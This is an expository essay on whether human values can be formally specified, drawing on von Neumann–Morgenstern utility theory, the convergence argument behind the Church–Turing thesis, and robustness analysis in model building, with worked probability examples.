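# Can human values be formally specified, and does agreement between independent formalisations show that a specification is right?

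## What would a formal specification of human values be?

A formal specification of human values is a mathematical object or a computer program that fixes, for every case in its domain, which outcomes or actions are better, required or allowed. "Treat applicants fairly" is not a formal specification, because two honest readers can apply it to the same case and reach opposite verdicts. "Give every applicant an equal chance in a lottery" comes much closer. Once someone has defined who counts as an applicant, every person or machine that follows the rule will assign the same chances. The rule's target is fairness, the informal notion it is supposed to capture. A precise rule can still miss its target, because people may mean something other than an equal lottery when they talk about fairness.

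Economists and decision theorists have long built formal specifications of values to model choice. AI researchers want them because a program that pursues an objective needs it in a form it can compute with. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who build a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really desire. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes the warning and points out that "purpose" and "values" could mean many different things in it.

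In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers about aligning AI systems with human values and judged that 79% of them neither define nor describe values. They found that 82% of the papers used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% relied on some form of utility maximisation, and 9% started from principles. These percentages are only a rough guide. The reviewers gathered their sample by following citations to four well-known papers, most of them about training systems on human feedback, so preferences were bound to feature heavily. Pairs of annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value.

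### From an ordering to numbers

The simplest candidate is a preference ordering, which records, for each pair of options in a set, which one a person likes at least as much as the other. Suppose she can compare every pair, and whenever she likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, she also likes A at least as much as C. Her preferences then rank the options from worst to best, with ties. If the set is finite, a utility function can represent this ranking by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for options she likes more and equal numbers for ties.

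Such numbers represent only the order of the options, which isn't enough for choices under risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives an example in which one coin flip yields options with utilities 2 and 4, and another yields options with utilities 0 and 5. The first flip has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the options unchanged, but the second flip then has the higher average, 5 against 3.

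The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern supplied what was missing in the 1940s. They considered preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield each of several outcomes with a known probability, and laid down four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. "I can't compare these" is not an available answer.
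- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if she ranks A above B and B above C, there is some probability at which she is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble on A with C as the losing prize.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble on A to an equally likely gamble on B, provided that both gambles have the same losing prize.

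The usual defence of transitivity is that someone who violates it will pay for a series of trades that leaves her with what she started with and less money. People cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, accepting a small risk of death for a small gain, which answers the objection that continuity fails when one of the outcomes is death. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, defend the independence axiom by arguing that someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.

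Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Her preferences determine this function except for the choice of zero point and unit, which is also the only difference between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

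A small case shows how it works. Someone prefers a permanent job (A) to a two-year contract (B), and the contract to unemployment (C). Asked about gambles, she turns out to be indifferent between the contract for certain and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of the permanent job and a 0.3 chance of unemployment. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Indifference means equal expected utility, so

u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

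If she obeys the axioms, that number also determines her preferences between gambles she has not been asked about. A coin flip between the contract and unemployment has expected utility 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. A 0.4 chance of the permanent job, with unemployment otherwise, has expected utility 0.4, so she prefers the second gamble. Replacing the utilities 1, 0.7 and 0 with 150, 135 and 100 changes none of these comparisons. The 0.7 is therefore a position on a scale rather than an amount of happiness. It places the contract seven tenths of the way from unemployment to the permanent job, as measured by the risks she would take.

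The theorem's axioms require only that preferences be consistent, so a sadist with consistent preferences satisfies them all. Philosophers also dispute whether reasonable people have to satisfy them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk as the four major challenges.

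### Rewards, rules, votes and procedures

A reward function assigns a number to each step of a decision process, typically based on the agent's observation and its next action. The value of a whole history is the sum R(step 1) + R(step 2) + …, often with later steps counting for less, and the agent tries to maximise the expected value. Bowling and colleagues show that the four axioms do not guarantee that a person's preferences can be represented this way if each reward may depend only on the latest step. Adding a fifth axiom guarantees this. It requires that when the same step is added to the start of two histories, the strength of the preference between them may change only by a fixed factor, which depends on the step and not on the histories. A reward function is therefore a utility function with extra structure. Engineers find it easier to write and train on than a general utility function,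 but it can express fewer preferences.

A set of obligations and permissions sorts actions rather than scoring them. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study a simple version, in which the agent may follow any policy in a set of acceptable policies and none outside it. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every state. Rights work in roughly this way. On Gabriel's account, a right marks out things that nobody may do to a person, however much other people would benefit. The drawback is that rules need exceptions. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) points out that values written as rules require an exhaustive set of conditions, though it adds that utility functions also have to account for exceptions and combinations.

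When people differ, a specification also needs a rule that turns their preferences into a single ranking or choice. Majority voting is one such rule. Adding up utilities is another, but the totals depend on the zero and unit of each person's scale, which can be chosen freely. Suppose Ann wants the town to build a park and Ben wants a library. If each has utility 1 for their favourite and 0 for the alternative, the totals tie. Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten leaves his preferences unchanged, but the library now wins by ten to one. The theorem offers no way to compare one person's utility with another's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, so anyone who adds utilities across people must also assume some way to compare them.

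The remaining candidate is a procedure rather than a ranking or a rule. Someone describes a process, such as a long period of informed reflection, and stipulates that whatever it produces is the answer.

### Direct and indirect specification

A direct specification of human values states what people value, as a ranking, a function or a list of duties. An indirect specification gives a procedure and defines what people value as the result. Similarly, "999,983" specifies a number directly, and "the largest prime number below one million" specifies the same number indirectly. The second expression is just as exact, and someone can write it without knowing the answer.

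Indirect specification is attractive because people who cannot write down their values might still be able to write down a good way of finding out what they are. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) mentions an ambitious example, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to extrapolate the future of humanity's moral development. Gabriel also counts several machine-learning methods as indirect. In inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, a program infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, and in imitation learning it copies an expert.

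Gabriel objects that moral questions remain, because somebody still has to decide which expert to copy, whose behaviour goes into the data, and whether to leave out people who behave monstrously. This seems right, and it applies just as much to idealised reflection, where somebody has to decide how long the reflection should last, what information people should have, and who takes part. Nobody has a definition of good reflection that is as widely agreed on as the definition of a prime number, and two reasonable-looking versions could give different answers.

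### What people choose, what they would choose, and what is good

"Human values" has at least three senses, and the same kind of formal object can serve any of them.

In the descriptive sense, people's values are whatever explains the choices they make. Researchers have the advantage of being able to observe choices, but choices can mislead them about what people prefer. Sotala cites a task called "Less Is More", in which a child points at one of two trays and receives the treats from the other. Three-year-olds frequently point at the fuller tray, even though they understand that this gets them fewer treats. An observer who took their choices literally would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

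The idealised sense refers to what people would choose if they had the relevant information and reasoned well. This solves the case of the children but not that of malice, because, as Gabriel notes with reference to Hume, a person with full information and flawless reasoning about means could still pursue any end, including hurting someone.

The normative sense concerns what is good or right, whether or not anyone would choose it. One reason for wanting this third sense is that preferences adapt. Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen the observation that a person with a life of misfortune behind her may have reconciled herself to very little, and it would be odd to conclude that very little is what she ought to get. (Decision theorists use "normative" more weakly, for how a person should choose given whatever she happens to prefer. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are normative in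 that sense only.)

Much confusion comes from switching between utility functions that model what people choose and those that model what is good. Two people can write utility functions that disagree and both be right, if one is modelling choices and the other goodness. Even perfect agreement between two functions about what people choose does not show what is good.

### Three standards of adequacy

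Suppose the target is settled. A specification can still fail in three quite different ways.

The formal language may be unable to express the value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of keeping a promise. Whether an action today keeps a promise depends on what somebody said last month, so a reward for the current step cannot easily reflect it unless the description of the current state includes the relevant history. Abel and colleagues allow for this kind of failure by separating the question of what the task is from the question of whether a reward can express it.

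The language may also contain the right object without anyone having a way to find it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function explains this by giving apples a higher value than oranges. Another gives a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. Both fit the evidence perfectly, but only the first is useful. Watching more purchases doesn't help by itself, because someone can always rewrite the second function to match the longer record. Meeting the standard of expressiveness makes the problem worse, because the richer the language, the more rival objects fit whatever people have done so far.

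Finally, a specification can be expressible and known, fit every case that anyone has met, and still produce an unacceptable result in a new one. Sotala's example comes from American property law, which traditionally gave a landowner control of everything above the land, to "an indefinite extent, upwards". This rule was harmless until the invention of the aeroplane, when it threatened to make every transcontinental flight a series of trespasses. Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. A record of the old preference without the reasons behind it would not have indicated that the rule should change.

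*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) presents theorems about a simplified model in which people and an artificial agent both assign values to states of the world on a common scale. One theorem says that if the researchers' specification of human values is wrong by any nontrivial amount, some catastrophic value functions will pass the test meant to exclude them. Another says that the more states people regard as perfect, the more misspecification the test can tolerate. These results are a problem for anyone who wants a guarantee, but they don't give the probability that a designer with a nearly correct specification ends up with one of the catastrophic functions.

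*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls a mathematically complete utility function "fundamentally impossible" to specify, arguing that no physical computer could map and evaluate every possibility. This is a good argument against a table with one row per possibility, but a much weaker one against a rule. The method of addition that schoolchildren learn covers infinitely many sums without listing them, and a short formula can likewise give a verdict on cases that no one will ever look at. It remains an open question whether any formula of manageable length matches what people value, and whether anyone could work out its verdicts in time to use them.

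It is hard to check a specification against cases that have not come up yet, because there are no known right answers to compare it with. One possible way round this comes from logic. In the 1930s several logicians separately defined what it is for a function to be computable. Their definitions picked out the same functions, and many people took the agreement as evidence that the informal notion had been captured. Similarly, if people who began from different ideas and worked independently wrote specifications of values that gave the same verdict on every case, their agreement might be a sign that the specifications were right. There is little such agreement so far. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) analysed 172 papers and found that even definitions of value alignment are diverse and often shallow, when authors give one at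 all. Agreement can also arise for reasons other than being right. Most of the papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed agree on maximising utility, but the reviewers trace this to a common source in economic theory, so the papers would share any mistakes they took from it.

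## Why did convergence persuade logicians that they had captured computability?

Logicians in the 1930s wanted to define precisely what an effective method is: roughly, a recipe that someone can follow by rote. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives four conditions. The method must consist of finitely many exact instructions, produce the result in finitely many steps if nobody makes a mistake, be something a human could in principle carry out with only pencil and paper, and require no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication meets all four. At the time, a "computer" was a person, and thousands of people did this kind of work for a living.

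The rough notion is enough for someone looking for a method, because people can recognise one when they see it. Proving that no method exists is harder. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann said that the main problem of mathematical logic was to find an effective method for deciding whether any given formula is provable in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". Someone who suspects that no such method exists can't check every possible method one by one, so she needs a definition that covers them all, including those nobody has thought of yet.

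### A false start

One early candidate was the class of primitive recursive functions, which Thoralf Skolem introduced in 1923. A primitive recursive definition gives a function's value at 0 and a rule for getting from its value at n to its value at n + 1, using only functions that already have such definitions. For addition, the two parts are

x + 0 = x

x + (n + 1) = (x + n) + 1.

The primitive recursive functions include nearly every function that people meet in ordinary arithmetic. Multiplication, for example, is repeated addition, and taking powers is repeated multiplication. But in 1928 Ackermann described a function that a person can calculate by rote and that is not primitive recursive. One of its inputs sets how far to go in the series from addition to multiplication to powers and beyond, and the function eventually grows faster than any primitive recursive function.

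A short argument also shows that some function a person can calculate by rote is not primitive recursive. Primitive recursive definitions are finite strings of symbols, so a person can list the ones for functions of a single number by rote, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Let g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. To calculate g(5), she finds the fifth definition on the list, applies it to 5 and adds one, which takes no ingenuity. But g differs from each fₙ at n, so it is not on the list and is not primitive recursive. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, points out that mathematicians routinely accept this kind of argument as a proof, even though it connects an informal notion with a formal one.

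Computer scientists later found a different description of the same class. The primitive recursive functions are exactly those that can be computed in a programming language where the number of times each loop runs is fixed before the loop starts. So two very different definitions can agree on every case and both be too narrow.

### Three definitions

At Princeton, Alonzo Church and his students Stephen Kleene and Barkley Rosser worked with the lambda calculus, a notation in which every expression stands for a function and calculating means substituting one expression into another. The number 3, for example, becomes the instruction to apply a function three times. A function is λ-definable if repeated substitution yields its values. Addition is easy, because one can apply a function m times and then n more times. Subtracting one is much harder, and Church had almost convinced himself that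 it was impossible when Kleene found a way in 1932. *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1* (Chen, 2026) quotes Kleene's recollection that every calculable function they tried afterwards turned out to be λ-definable, and Church began to ask whether all calculable functions were.

Kurt Gödel presented the general recursive functions in lectures at Princeton in 1934, building on an idea of Jacques Herbrand's. A finite set of equations defines each function, and a person calculates its values by substituting numbers for variables and replacing equals with equals. The equations need not follow the primitive recursive pattern, so long as they yield exactly one value for every input, so Ackermann's function qualifies. The argument with g no longer works, because listing these functions would require first excluding the sets of equations that yield no value for some input, and no procedure that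 fits the formal definitions can do that.

Alan Turing, working in Cambridge, described an imaginary machine with a tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table fixes what the machine prints, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. A function is Turing-computable if some such machine, given any input, produces the function's value and then stops. Emil Post independently arrived at much the same idea. He imagined a worker who can step left or right along a row of boxes, check whether a box is marked, and add or erase the mark.

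Church and Kleene proved that the λ-definable functions are the same as the general recursive functions. Turing learned of Church's proposal while preparing his own paper for publication, and quickly proved that his machines compute the same functions. The three definitions are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they cover exactly the same functions, though they are worded differently.

Such proofs work by imitation. To show that every Turing-computable function is general recursive, a logician represents the machine's whole situation (the tape, the scanner's position and the internal state) by a single code number. Getting from one situation to the next is then a matter of simple arithmetic. Let state(n, j) be the code number after j steps on input n, and let h(n) be the first step at which the machine has stopped. The function that the machine computes is

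f(n) = output(state(n, h(n))).

The functions "state" and "output" are primitive recursive. Only the search for h(n) requires general recursion, because there may be no way to tell in advance how long it will take. For the other direction, the logician builds Turing machines for the few basic operations that generate all the general recursive functions. Together, the two halves prove infinitely many cases, so nobody has to check each one.

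### The argument from agreement

In 1936 Church proposed to define an effectively calculable function as a general recursive or λ-definable one. He argued that the equivalence of two such different definitions, which he thought equally natural, supported his proposal. Post objected that this was a hypothesis, and that calling it a definition would blind people to the need to keep verifying it. The hypothesis, now known as the Church–Turing thesis, is that a Turing machine can compute every function for which there is an effective method. Church and Turing each proved in 1936 that no procedure of the kind he had formalised solves Hilbert and Ackermann's problem, but the thesis is needed to conclude that no effective method of any kind solves it.

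By 1952 Kleene had a longer list of equivalent definitions, including Turing's machines and systems of Post's. He thought their equivalence was a strong indication that the class of functions was fundamental. Turing's student Robin Gandy later named this the argument by confluence. Kleene also had evidence from individual cases, since every effectively calculable function anyone had examined had turned out to be Turing-computable. Turing had begun collecting such cases by showing that his machines can generate the digits of π, e and every real solution to a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

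In 1946 Gödel said that Turing's concept was so important because it gave, for the first time, an absolute definition of an interesting epistemological notion, one that does not depend on the chosen formalism. Provability does depend on the formalism, since a sentence that is provable from one set of axioms may not be provable from another, and logicians can keep adding axioms to get more theorems. But once a system for describing calculations is as strong as Turing's machines, adding more effective operations has never let it compute a new function.

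Convergence is good evidence that the class does not depend on anyone's choice of notation. It is weaker evidence that the class matches the informal notion, as several logicians pointed out, because equivalent definitions are either all correct or all incorrect. Georg Kreisel asked in 1965, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" Elliott Mendelson called the argument inconclusive, because the definitions might all describe a concept related to effective computability but not identical to it. Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich called it weak. They also gave little weight to the lack of counterexamples, since Newtonian mechanics had lasted far longer than the seventy years that Church's proposal had by then survived.

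Church and Kleene worked together, Gödel lectured on his definition in the same town, and Church expected from the start that any plausible rival would turn out to be no broader than his own, so their agreement is less impressive than agreement between strangers would have been. Turing, however, started from a different idea and had his definition before he heard about Church's, which makes a shared mistake less likely.

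People have sometimes concluded more from the agreement than it supports. The computer scientist Allen Newell, for example, took it to show what machines in general can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the definitions were meant to describe what a person can do by rote, so their equivalence is little evidence of what a physical device could do. Imagine a machine that takes half as long over each step as over the one before. It would finish infinitely many steps within twice the time its first step takes, so it could determine whether any given Turing machine ever stops. No Turing machine can do this for every case. Nobody knows how to build the accelerating machine, but the example shows that agreement between definitions of one concept isn't automatically evidence about a related concept.

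### What changed Gödel's mind

Gödel was not convinced by the early agreement, even though one of the definitions was his own. Church wrote to Kleene in November 1935 that Gödel had regarded the proposal to use λ-definability as "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church had replied that if Gödel came up with any definition that seemed even partly satisfactory, he would prove that λ-definability covered it. When Gödel defined the general recursive functions, Church and Kleene proved that λ-definability covered them. But Gödel later said that in 1934 he had not been at all convinced that his concept covered every possible recursion. As far as Kleene could tell, Gödel accepted the thesis only after Turing's work appeared, and he then called Turing's analysis correct beyond any doubt.

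Turing had started from the person who does the calculating. Suppose she is adding 478 and 356 on squared paper. She looks at the last column, adds 8 and 6, writes 4 and carries 1. She moves one column to the left, adds 7, 5 and 1, writes 3 and again carries 1. In the last column she adds 4, 3 and 1 and writes 8, which gives 834. The numbers could be a mile long and she would still need to look at only one column at a time and remember only whether she was carrying. Turing argued that all calculation by rote has limits of this kind:

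- She uses finitely many different symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would look so alike that she couldn't tell them apart.
- She can take in only a limited number of squares at once, and when she shifts her attention, the new squares lie within a fixed distance of ones she has just seen.
- What she does next depends only on the symbols in front of her and her state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter.
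- Everything she does breaks down into simple operations, each of which changes at most one symbol, in a square she is looking at.

Turing then described a machine with the same limits. If the person can take in up to B squares at a glance and move up to L squares at once, so can the machine, and its internal states correspond to her states of mind. An ordinary Turing machine, which reads one square and moves one square at a time, can imitate this machine by taking several small steps for each big one. So if the list is right, a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person can do by rote.

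Turing answered the possible objection that a state of mind is much richer than the state of a machine. He argued that a person doing a computation could do without states of mind by writing herself a note at each step, with instructions for that step and for writing the next note. If she takes a break and loses track, she needs only the note and the symbols on the paper to carry on.

The step from the list to the thesis is a theorem, but the list itself rests on what Turing called a direct appeal to intuition. He thought every argument for his thesis had to appeal to intuition and was therefore rather unsatisfactory mathematically. Gandy complained that Turing moved too quickly from a two-dimensional sheet of paper to a one-dimensional tape. Gödel objected in 1972 that the mind is constantly developing, so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. This objection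 seems stronger against the claim that Turing machines can do whatever mathematicians can do than against the Church–Turing thesis, because someone who has to develop new mental powers during a calculation is no longer following a recipe by rote.

*Confluence and Classification* (Chen 2024) compares Turing's role with that of the physicist Jean Perrin, who famously collected thirteen ways of determining Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. The philosopher Penelope Maddy points out that different methods of calculating atomic weights already agreed by 1860, and that the evidence that later established the existence of atoms was of a new kind. Perrin had studied the irregular jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid closely enough to confirm Einstein's predictions about it. On Chen's account, Perrin and Turing each made the existing agreement more convincing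 by showing what the different results had been converging on.

### Squeezing the informal notion

Kreisel, who had asked about systematic error, also devised a way to rule it out in some cases, by placing an informal notion between two formal ones. Suppose that everything that meets a formal condition S clearly falls under the informal notion, and that everything that falls under the informal notion clearly meets another formal condition N. Such conditions are easy to find. As Smith says, anyone who is at least seven foot six is tall, and anyone who is tall is at least four foot six, but people can still argue about the heights in between. If someone can also prove that everything that meets N meets S, then S, N and the informal notion all cover exactly the same cases.

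Kreisel applied this to validity. Informally, an argument in first-order logic is valid if no interpretation of its non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. It's unclear how exotic these interpretations may be, but an argument is certainly valid if its conclusion is provable from its premises by the standard rules, because each rule obviously preserves truth. And a valid argument has no counterexample about the natural numbers. For example, "all As are Bs, so all Bs are As" is invalid because it fails when the As are the multiples of four and the Bs are the even numbers. It is a theorem that any first-order argument without a counterexample about the natural numbers is provable. So the uncertainty about exotic interpretations doesn't affect which arguments are valid.

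Smith gives a similar argument for the Church–Turing thesis. His sufficient condition for a function to be computable is that it is general recursive, since a person can follow the instructions of the corresponding Turing machine. His necessary condition is that an algorithm can compute it, in a very broad sense of "algorithm" that Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii worked out in the 1950s. The workspace can be any network of cells, and it can grow and change shape during the calculation. A single step can replace a patch of the network as large as a galaxy, as long as each algorithm has some upper limit on the patch's size. Nobody could calculate like this with a pencil, but a necessary condition may let in too much as long as it leaves nothing out. Coding each state of the workspace as a number, as in the equivalence proofs, shows that even these procedures compute only general recursive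 functions.

This answers Kreisel's question much better than another equivalent definition would. A sceptic now has to name a method that people could follow by rote but that breaks one of the generous limits, for example by using infinitely many symbols or requiring the person to become cleverer as she works. It's hard to see what such a method would look like.

Smith admits that his is a minority view and that the argument needs some preparation, because the everyday idea of what "can be computed" leaves open who is computing, with what equipment and in how much time. Logicians had already narrowed it down to what someone with fixed, finite abilities could do in separate steps, given unlimited time and paper. They could instead have required the calculation to be feasible in practice, which would have led to a different class of functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises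 a related difficulty for attempts to prove the thesis from axioms about calculation, since somebody still has to judge whether the axioms describe the informal notion correctly. Squeezing still requires a judgement of this kind, but it is easier to judge that rote methods respect some upper limit than that a particular formalism covers them all.

### Randomness, where the definitions do not all agree

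Mathematicians have also tried to define randomness for infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, and again several definitions coincide. One requires the sequence to pass every statistical test of a certain computable kind. Another requires that no betting strategy of a suitable computable kind can make unlimited money by predicting its digits. A third requires that no program much shorter than an opening stretch of the sequence can produce that stretch. All three pick out the same sequences, called Martin-Löf random after Per Martin-Löf, who proposed the test definition in the 1960s. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, who wrote a textbook on the subject, took the agreement as evidence that the definitions capture the intuitive notion, and Jean-Paul Delahaye proposed a thesis modelled on Church and Turing's.

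Christopher Porter argued in 2021 that this evidence is not convincing, because other definitions of randomness disagree with Martin-Löf's and have their own sets of equivalents. As Chen explains, one rival is a stricter notion called 2-randomness, which also has equivalent definitions in terms of tests, betting and compression. Roughly, a sequence is 2-random if it passes Martin-Löf's tests even when the tests can use a complete list of which computer programs eventually stop. One sequence that is random by Martin-Löf's definition but not 2-random is the binary digits of the probability that a program will eventually stop if coin flips determine its code. Someone with the list could calculate every digit.

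Porter concludes that equivalence supports the claim that definitions capture an informal notion only if there is a single cluster of equivalent definitions. Computability has one cluster, but randomness has several, and he thinks each helps clarify a notion that no single definition captures. This seems right for Martin-Löf's definition. The agreement between tests, betting and compression shows that the three approaches are closely related, but it occurs at more than one level of strictness, so it doesn't show which level people mean by "random".

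### Other uses of convergence

Mathematicians often appeal to convergence for practical reasons unrelated to capturing an informal notion, and Chen distinguishes three. Convergence suggests conjectures, as when Post predicted that his system of boxes would be equivalent to general recursiveness. It reassures mathematicians that their informal proofs are rigorous, so a textbook writer can describe an algorithm in English and trust that a formal version exists. It also shows that a result does not depend on an arbitrary way of coding the problem.

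The danger of a bad coding is real. In 1993 Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani defined quantum Turing machines without restricting the numbers that govern their transitions. Leonard Adleman and colleagues then proved that such machines could solve problems no ordinary computer can, because one could hide the answers in the digits of those numbers. Bernstein and Vazirani restricted the numbers in the 1997 version of their paper.

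None of these uses requires the shared definition to match anything people had in mind beforehand. Chen's example is a theory of computations that can run past infinitely many steps. Its definitions agree well, although hardly anyone had a prior notion of such computations. Chen leaves to a planned sequel the use of convergence as evidence that a definition is correct, fruitful or robust.

### Why the case was so favourable

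Computability had two further advantages as a target. One was that the formal definitions could be wrong only by leaving something out. Nobody seriously doubted that Turing-computable functions are effectively calculable, since a person can follow the machine's instructions. Critics therefore knew to look for a function that was effectively calculable but not Turing-computable.

The other is that logicians agreed about particular cases before they agreed about a definition. They could tell whether following a given procedure took any ingenuity. This is why Ackermann's function was enough to show that primitive recursion was too narrow to define what people can calculate. No one tried to save the definition by insisting that the function wasn't calculable. If some logicians had done so, and others had sided with Ackermann, each camp could have found equivalent definitions of its own preferred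 class of functions.

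## When does agreement between formalisations count as evidence?

Two people who arrive at the same definition may both be right, or they may have made the same mistake. Their agreement is evidence that they are right only to the extent that they were more likely to agree if they were right than if they were wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose Maya and Tom each write a formal definition of the same informal notion. Each has a 0.5 chance of getting it right, and anyone who gets it wrong is equally likely to write any of ten wrong definitions. They then discover that their definitions give the same verdict on every case.

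If they worked independently, there are two ways this could have happened:

both right: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

both wrong in the same way: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025

The 0.1 is the probability that Tom, if wrong, chose the same wrong definition as Maya, whichever one she chose. The total probability of agreement is 0.275, so the probability that they are right, given that they agree, is 0.25 / 0.275, or about 0.91.

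Now suppose there is a 0.5 chance that both of them copied a template, such as a definition in a textbook, and that the template also has a 0.5 chance of being right. If they copied, they were certain to agree. If they didn't, the earlier numbers apply. This gives

agree and right: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375

agree and wrong: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.2625

and the probability that they are right is 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.2625), or about 0.59. If they always copy, agreement is certain whether the template is right or wrong, so the probability stays at 0.5. Tom's definition is then just Maya's definition again.

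Adding a third person who agrees does not make up for this. If three people work independently and agree, the probability that they are right rises to 0.99. But if there is a prior probability of 0.5 that all three copied one template, it is only about 0.55, which is lower than with two people. Three people working independently would rarely all agree, so their agreement makes it more likely that they copied. The probability of copying is 0.78 after two people agree and 0.89 after three.

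### Independent lies

Biologists have a similar problem with mathematical models. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) wrote that a faithful model of an ecosystem might need a hundred equations that nobody could solve and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Biologists therefore simplify, but then can't always tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins suggested building several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption, so that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If the models all lead to a similar result, it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them.

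His main example was the claim that species in unpredictable environments evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions. One of his models had two separate habitats and another had a continuous range of them, and both supported the claim. But both assumed that evolution pushes populations towards the best available design, and neither included genetics. So he added a model of a single gene with two variants, which supported the claim too. Philosophers now call this way of checking results robustness analysis.

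Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, used probability to explain the method's appeal. If each of m independent derivations has probability p of going wrong, the probability that they all go wrong is pᵐ. With three derivations and p = 0.1, that is 0.001. By contrast, a single argument with three steps, each with a 0.1 chance of being wrong, fails with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27.

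The calculation depends on independence, and Wimsatt describes a case where biologists wrongly assumed it. Group selection is the idea that evolution can favour a trait because groups that have it do better than groups that lack it. In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of group selection, almost all of which predicted that it would rarely matter. But when he tested flour beetles, group selection was often strong enough to outweigh opposing selection between individuals.

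Wade reexamined the models and found five assumptions that they tended to share. Every model relied on at least three of them, and five models relied on all of them. All five assumptions were unrealistic, and each made group selection look weaker than it is. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, although differences in reproduction have a much larger effect on selection.

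The biologists who built these models hadn't set out to discredit group selection, and some were sympathetic to it. Wimsatt thinks they made the same mistakes because they had all learned to think of a group as just a collection of individuals. This is a guess about their psychology, but the models share those assumptions whether or not he is right about their origin. An experiment with flour beetles exposed the problem, but someone who formalises fairness has no comparable experiment to run.

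### What if the models share a false assumption?

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, argued that agreement between models is not a form of evidence in its own right. As Weisberg (2005) explains their reasoning in *Robustness Analysis*, if biologists know that at least one of the models is true, anything that follows from all of them is true. But if they know that every model is false, or don't know whether any is true, the fact that a result follows from all of them is no evidence for it. Orzack and Sober also pointed out that Levins had told biologists to give their models a common assumption, which guarantees that the models are not independent.

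Their claim about the case where nobody knows whether any model is true seems too strong. Nobody knows whether Maya or Tom is right either, but their agreement can raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.91 because each is fairly likely to be right and they are unlikely to make the same mistake. The point about common assumptions is much harder to answer and is closely related to Kreisel's worry about systematic error.

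Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that a model is usually partly true and partly false. Several models can share a core, C, and differ in their other parts, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C combined with each V implies a result, R, and the Vs cover every possibility, then C alone implies R. In practice the Vs never cover every possibility, but a wide enough range makes it reasonable to think that C usually leads to R. Levins agreed that this supports R itself only if there are other reasons to believe C.

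Weisberg's example is a model of predators and prey in which the ratio of the average number of predators to the average number of prey is

r × b / m

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, and b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that harms both species lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls and the prey do better relative to their predators. This still happens when biologists limit how many prey the environment can support, and when they assume that predators can eat only so much. So the result doesn't depend on leaving those complications out. Whether it is true of sharks and cod depends on whether the core of the model describes them, and piling up more models with the same core will not settle that.

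Suppose ten economists formalise values by starting from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, make different further assumptions, and arrive at the same ranking of policies. Their agreement is a reason to think that the ranking follows from the axioms and not from the further assumptions. It isn't a reason to accept the axioms, since none of the economists tried to do without them. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* sets a demanding standard for high confidence that the shared assumptions lead to the result. Researchers would have to show that the result doesn't depend on any of the false assumptions in the models.

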